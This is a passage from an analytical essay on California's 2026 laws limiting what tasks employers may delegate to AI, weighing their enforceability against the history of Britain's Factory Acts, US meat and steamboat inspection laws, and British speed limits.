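California has begun to name tasks that AI may not take over. One of its 2026 laws, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, although AI may still advise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Limits on named tasks are easiest to enforce when customers or patients can see who did the work, because any of them can then report an offence. A patient can tell whether a doctor examined her, but not whether the doctor exercised judgment or repeated what the software suggested.

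A staffing minimum is simple to check. Suppose a call centre handles 200,000 calls a month and the law requires one human agent for every 10,000. An inspector would check that 20 agents are on the payroll. The firm could still send every call to AI, but because it has to pay the agents anyway, it has some reason to give them calls. A headcount does not measure skill, however. TechTarget reports that AI agents in call centres pass difficult cases to people, while AI also takes over the junior work through which people used to learn to handle such cases. After a few years, the firm might still employ the required 20 agents, but they might be unable to handle the cases AI passes to them.

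Logged review times catch crude cheating, since a reviewer who records 20 hours of reading in an eight-hour shift must have had several files open at once. They do not catch a reviewer who opens one file at a time without reading it.

A cap on cases per reviewer is the closest equivalent to the mill's closing time. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour, so the law allows each reviewer 16 cases in an eight-hour day. An employer whose software flags 1,000 workers in a month of 21 working days then needs three reviewers. If it employs only one, she must decide about 48 cases a day, at ten minutes each, and the firm is breaking the law whatever her log shows. An inspector can check this with only the number of cases and the number of reviewers. The cap cannot make reviewers think carefully, but it removes much of the profit in hurrying them, provided that the firm cannot give them other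 work in the time saved.

The definition of a case is the weak point, since an employer could claim that software was only one factor in its decision, as it can under California's SB 947. A cap that counted every dismissal, with or without software, would close this gap but burden employers who use no AI. Congress accepted a similar drawback in the Keating-Owen Act of 1916, which covered even goods that no child had touched.

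Even a number that is easy to check can stop measuring what matters. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Computing was getting cheaper, so developers would soon have been able to train a model with that many operations for far less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause. The Factory Acts' limits on hours had a milder version of this problem, since owners could run their machines faster within the legal day.

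### Competitors beyond the law's reach

Whether a national rule can reach every serious competitor depends on where the work has to be done. A care home in Leeds competes with other homes nearby, so a British staffing rule would bind all of them. The same rule would not bind all the competitors of a Leeds call centre, which include any centre abroad with good software and an internet connection.

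Governments can extend their reach by regulating decisions about people in their country, wherever the company is based. Drivers successfully used such rules in Amsterdam to challenge dismissals by Uber, whose parent company is American. They work much less well when a firm buys finished work from abroad. A set of accounts does not show whether a person or an AI prepared it, just as a piece of cloth did not show how long its weaver had worked.

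The British cotton industry grew under the Factory Acts, which shows that a rule does not always have to cover every competitor. But a country whose firms lack the lead that Britain's had would take a bigger risk by acting alone, and the United States and China have so far not agreed on a common limit on what firms may delegate to AI.

### Firms that might want a rule

The largest American meatpackers opposed federal inspection until they began to lose customers. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described the filth in Chicago's packing plants, and the public lost trust in their meat. The packers came to see inspection as a way to regain that trust and supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, after making sure that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors. Small packers had more trouble than large ones with the other costs of complying.

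A bank or an insurer might ask for a rule on AI delegation for the same reason, if customers began to avoid companies whose decisions they did not trust. But the companies that called for common limits in 2026 were AI developers asking for limits on their own industry. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms that use AI would also gain from a common limit, but this result depends on untested assumptions about demand.

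A law can pass without employers' support. Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act even though most owners who took a public position opposed it. Employers' support also has a drawback, because those who back a law may press for easier terms, as both the packers and the Staffordshire potters did.

### Allies with other priorities

The ten-hours campaign had powerful allies in Parliament, but many of them deserted it in May 1844 to keep Peel in office. The best-organised supporters of limits on workplace AI are the unions. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) claimed victory when Newsom signed the workplace AI bills it had sponsored. A year earlier it had failed to prevent his veto of a broader bill, so its influence is limited even in a state where it is strong.

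A wider coalition may be forming around other complaints about AI. Kim, in *What the Luddites tell us about the US midterms*, writes that young Americans struggling to find work turned out in large numbers in November 2026 to vote against President Trump's party. In more than 40 cities and counties, voters also backed tighter regulation of data centres because residents were worried about electricity bills, water shortages and noise. A town could solve all three problems while every employer in it replaced its staff with AI. But the landowners' complaint about the Corn Laws had equally little to do with children's hours, and their votes still counted toward limiting those hours.

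Workers today can vote, which gives them one clear advantage over the mill workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. In Diplomatic Courier, they argue that it took democratic reform and legal trade unions, not kindness from employers, to share the gains of industry. Their argument fits the later nineteenth century better than the Factory Acts of 1833 to 1850, which Parliament passed before most working men could vote.

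### The weavers whom mills no longer needed

Mills depended on the women and young persons whose hours Parliament limited. Handloom weavers, who made cloth at home or in small workshops, were in a weaker position. From the 1770s spinning machines produced so much cheap yarn that weavers were in great demand. Power looms later began to do the weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for the cotton trade:

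| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 20s | 8s 3d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 10s 1d | 10s 4d |

Power looms cannot explain the whole fall in weavers' pay, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had probably entered the trade during the good years. But the looms removed any hope that pay would recover. The weavers petitioned for help, and a parliamentary committee documented their poverty in 1835, but they never got a limit comparable to the ten-hour day.

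Acemoglu and Johnson explain how a machine can raise output per worker and still lower wages. Suppose ten clerks settle 100 insurance claims a day and an eleventh would settle ten more. After the firm buys AI, two clerks settle 200 claims a day, and a third would add only five. Output per clerk has risen from 10 to 100, but another clerk is now worth half as much to the employer. Wages depend on how much the next worker would add, so they can fall unless the firm expands enough or finds new tasks for people.

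In *On the future of think tanks in an age of AI*, the economist Kristian Niemietz takes comfort from the fact that machines have destroyed jobs for over two centuries, yet Britain's employment rate reached a record high in 2019. But employment can rise even as pay falls. The number of weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820, while their pay fell by more than half.

A limit can still be imposed when workers are replaceable. Pottery masters who could use steam instead of boys had less reason to resist a law that took the boys out of the workshop. Replaceability helps a law that removes people from a job but hinders one that tries to keep them there.

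Acemoglu and Johnson argue that AI could raise the demand for workers if developers designed it to help people solve problems instead of replacing them. They describe this as a choice, and it may be one for a government or a large AI developer, but a firm under competitive pressure may be unable to choose the more expensive design if its competitors don't.

### From visitors to inspectors

The Act of 1802 created visitors with the power to enter mills, but this power fell out of use. According to the University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors, those appointed rarely reported, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few owners who continued to register.

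American steamboat laws went through a similar sequence. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. Congress required inspections that year but let local judges choose the inspectors and did not define a safe boiler. An Act of 1852 set detailed standards and required licences for pilots and engineers, but local officials still did the inspecting. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overcrowded and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications in 1871.

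Legal critics of California's SB 1047 have concluded from this history that AI standards should be precise, that one expert body should have the power to enforce them, and that regulation should cover how people use a technology as well as how companies build it. The EU's AI Act covers both use and design, but its technical standards are unfinished. Each country also enforces the Act through its own authorities, which could allow the kind of uneven inspection that weakened the early steamboat laws.

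The layoff notices that California's SB 951 requires will at least provide public evidence. Each must open with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement", as National Law Review reports, and must give the number of affected employees and where they work. But the notices will contain only what employers choose to admit, whereas Horner's reports drew on what he and his deputies had seen in the mills. Visits by inspectors would not be enough either if the law were badly drafted, as Horner found in *Ryder v Mills*.

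### Victims the public can see

British drivers faced an enforced speed limit only after cars had killed a great many people who did not own a car. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) recounts that motorists largely ignored the early limits and that Parliament scrapped them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, when barely a tenth of households had a car. The harm to outsiders was very visible, and pedestrians had an association to speak for them. A 30-mile-an-hour limit for built-up areas followed in 1935. Speed was easy to measure, and police in unmarked cars enforced the limit. In its first full year, courts issued more than 75,000 fines and road deaths fell by over 10 per cent, though one year's figures are not enough to separate the limit's effect from that of everything else that changed.

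Some victims of AI delegation are as easy to identify as the injured mill workers whom Sadler brought before a committee. A worker whom software wrongly marks absent, for example, has a personnel file and often a union. But a job applicant whom software rejects may never learn why. The gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues has no particular victim whom a campaigner could bring before a committee. Even sympathetic victims may go unprotected, as handloom weavers and children who plaited straw at home did.

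### Effects, practices and red flags

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws a different lesson from industrial history in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, arguing that governments should regulate a technology's effects instead of the technology itself. He writes that American regulators controlled railway rates and workers' safety but not the tracks and switches.

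Parliament was concerned about damage to children's health, but the Factory Acts limited the hours children worked instead of prohibiting the damage itself. Doctors could not agree on how much work injured a child, so a law against "harmful overwork" would have reopened that argument at every trial. A law against "unfair" automated dismissals might raise the same problem, whereas a cap on how many cases each reviewer handles would not. The cap might miss some unfair decisions and burden some careful employers, which is the usual drawback of a rule that inspectors can apply.

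Wheeler also sees two difficulties in applying industrial regulation to AI. One is that firms will use AI in so many activities that no single agency could oversee it. Parliament dealt with the variety of British industry by adding trades one at a time over the 45 years between the Acts of 1833 and 1878. Existing regulators of hospitals, banks and workplaces could cover AI sooner by sharing the work, if they had common standards. The other difficulty is how fast AI could spread. By Wheeler's account, the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave governments time to respond.

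Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes limits on AI, likens resistance to AI to the British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Crooked Timber replies that Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines that frightened horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. This weakens the comparison but does not refute it, because a speed limit of four miles an hour remained until 1896 and applied to light cars as well as to twelve-ton steam engines. A rule that suited the machines of 1865 was still being applied to later ones that it did not suit. Limits on AI delegation could become outdated in the same way, and sooner, unless legislators have to review them at set dates.

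### Protection from work or a place in it?

The Acts shortened or ended work that harmed the people doing it, while many proposed limits on AI would keep people in work that a machine could do. Technical progress made the Acts easier to obey, because an owner who lost an hour of the working day could recover some of the output by installing faster machines. But a rule that reserves tasks for people gets more expensive as AI gets cheaper. If a worker costs 100 and the AI costs 70, the rule costs the employer 30. If the AI's price falls to 20, the rule costs 80, and the employer has far more to gain by breaking it or moving the work abroad.

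Kim describes how the Luddites, skilled textile workers who smashed machinery to keep it out of their trades, faced 12,000 troops, and how the government hanged 17 of them at York in January 1813. Their defeat is better evidence of how little power people without votes had than of how a law protecting jobs would have worked, but it is still discouraging.

The two aims were never completely separate, since Fielden and many mill workers hoped that shorter hours would also create jobs. Some modern rules also resemble the Acts more than this objection allows. SB 947, like the Acts, limits how an employer may use its power over its existing workers, and it does not reserve a job for anyone. The objection is therefore strong against caps on automation but weak against rules on how software may discipline or dismiss people.

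### One success among many attempts

The other objection is that the Factory Acts are famous because they eventually worked, and looking only at successes can make an irrelevant condition seem important. Suppose that 100 campaigns try to limit a profitable practice and ten succeed. If nine of the ten successes and 81 of the 90 failures had a strong ally outside the industry, then campaigns succeeded 10 per cent of the time with or without such an ally. Someone who studied only the successes would see an ally in nine of the ten and might conclude that it helped.

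Nobody has made such a count for limits on industry. The cases here include failures, such as the unenforced Acts before 1833, the workshop law of 1867 and the hours convention that Britain never ratified, but they are too few and too closely related to test seven conditions separately. Britain's early laws failed to meet several conditions at once, so it is impossible to tell from them which one mattered most. The conditions are more useful for identifying a limit's likely weaknesses than for predicting that it will succeed.

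Failed attempts can also help later ones succeed. The University of Oxford credits the 1802 Act with establishing the principle that conditions in factories were Parliament's business. Later campaigners could then argue about how far the law should go instead of whether there should be one. This makes the early failures look less discouraging, but only in hindsight, since fewer historians would have studied a failed law that led to nothing.

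Searching more recent history for better examples might not help. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) argues that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only past event in which machines displaced workers on the scale that some people now expect from AI. It also argues that writers on automation usually rely on simplistic accounts of the Industrial Revolution, which make the outcome look too comfortable. If the paper is right about the scale, the best comparison is a single case, and further evidence has to come from within it. The most useful approach would be to compare trades that Parliament regulated at different times, or districts where magistrates applied the same Act differently, as they did during the relay dispute.
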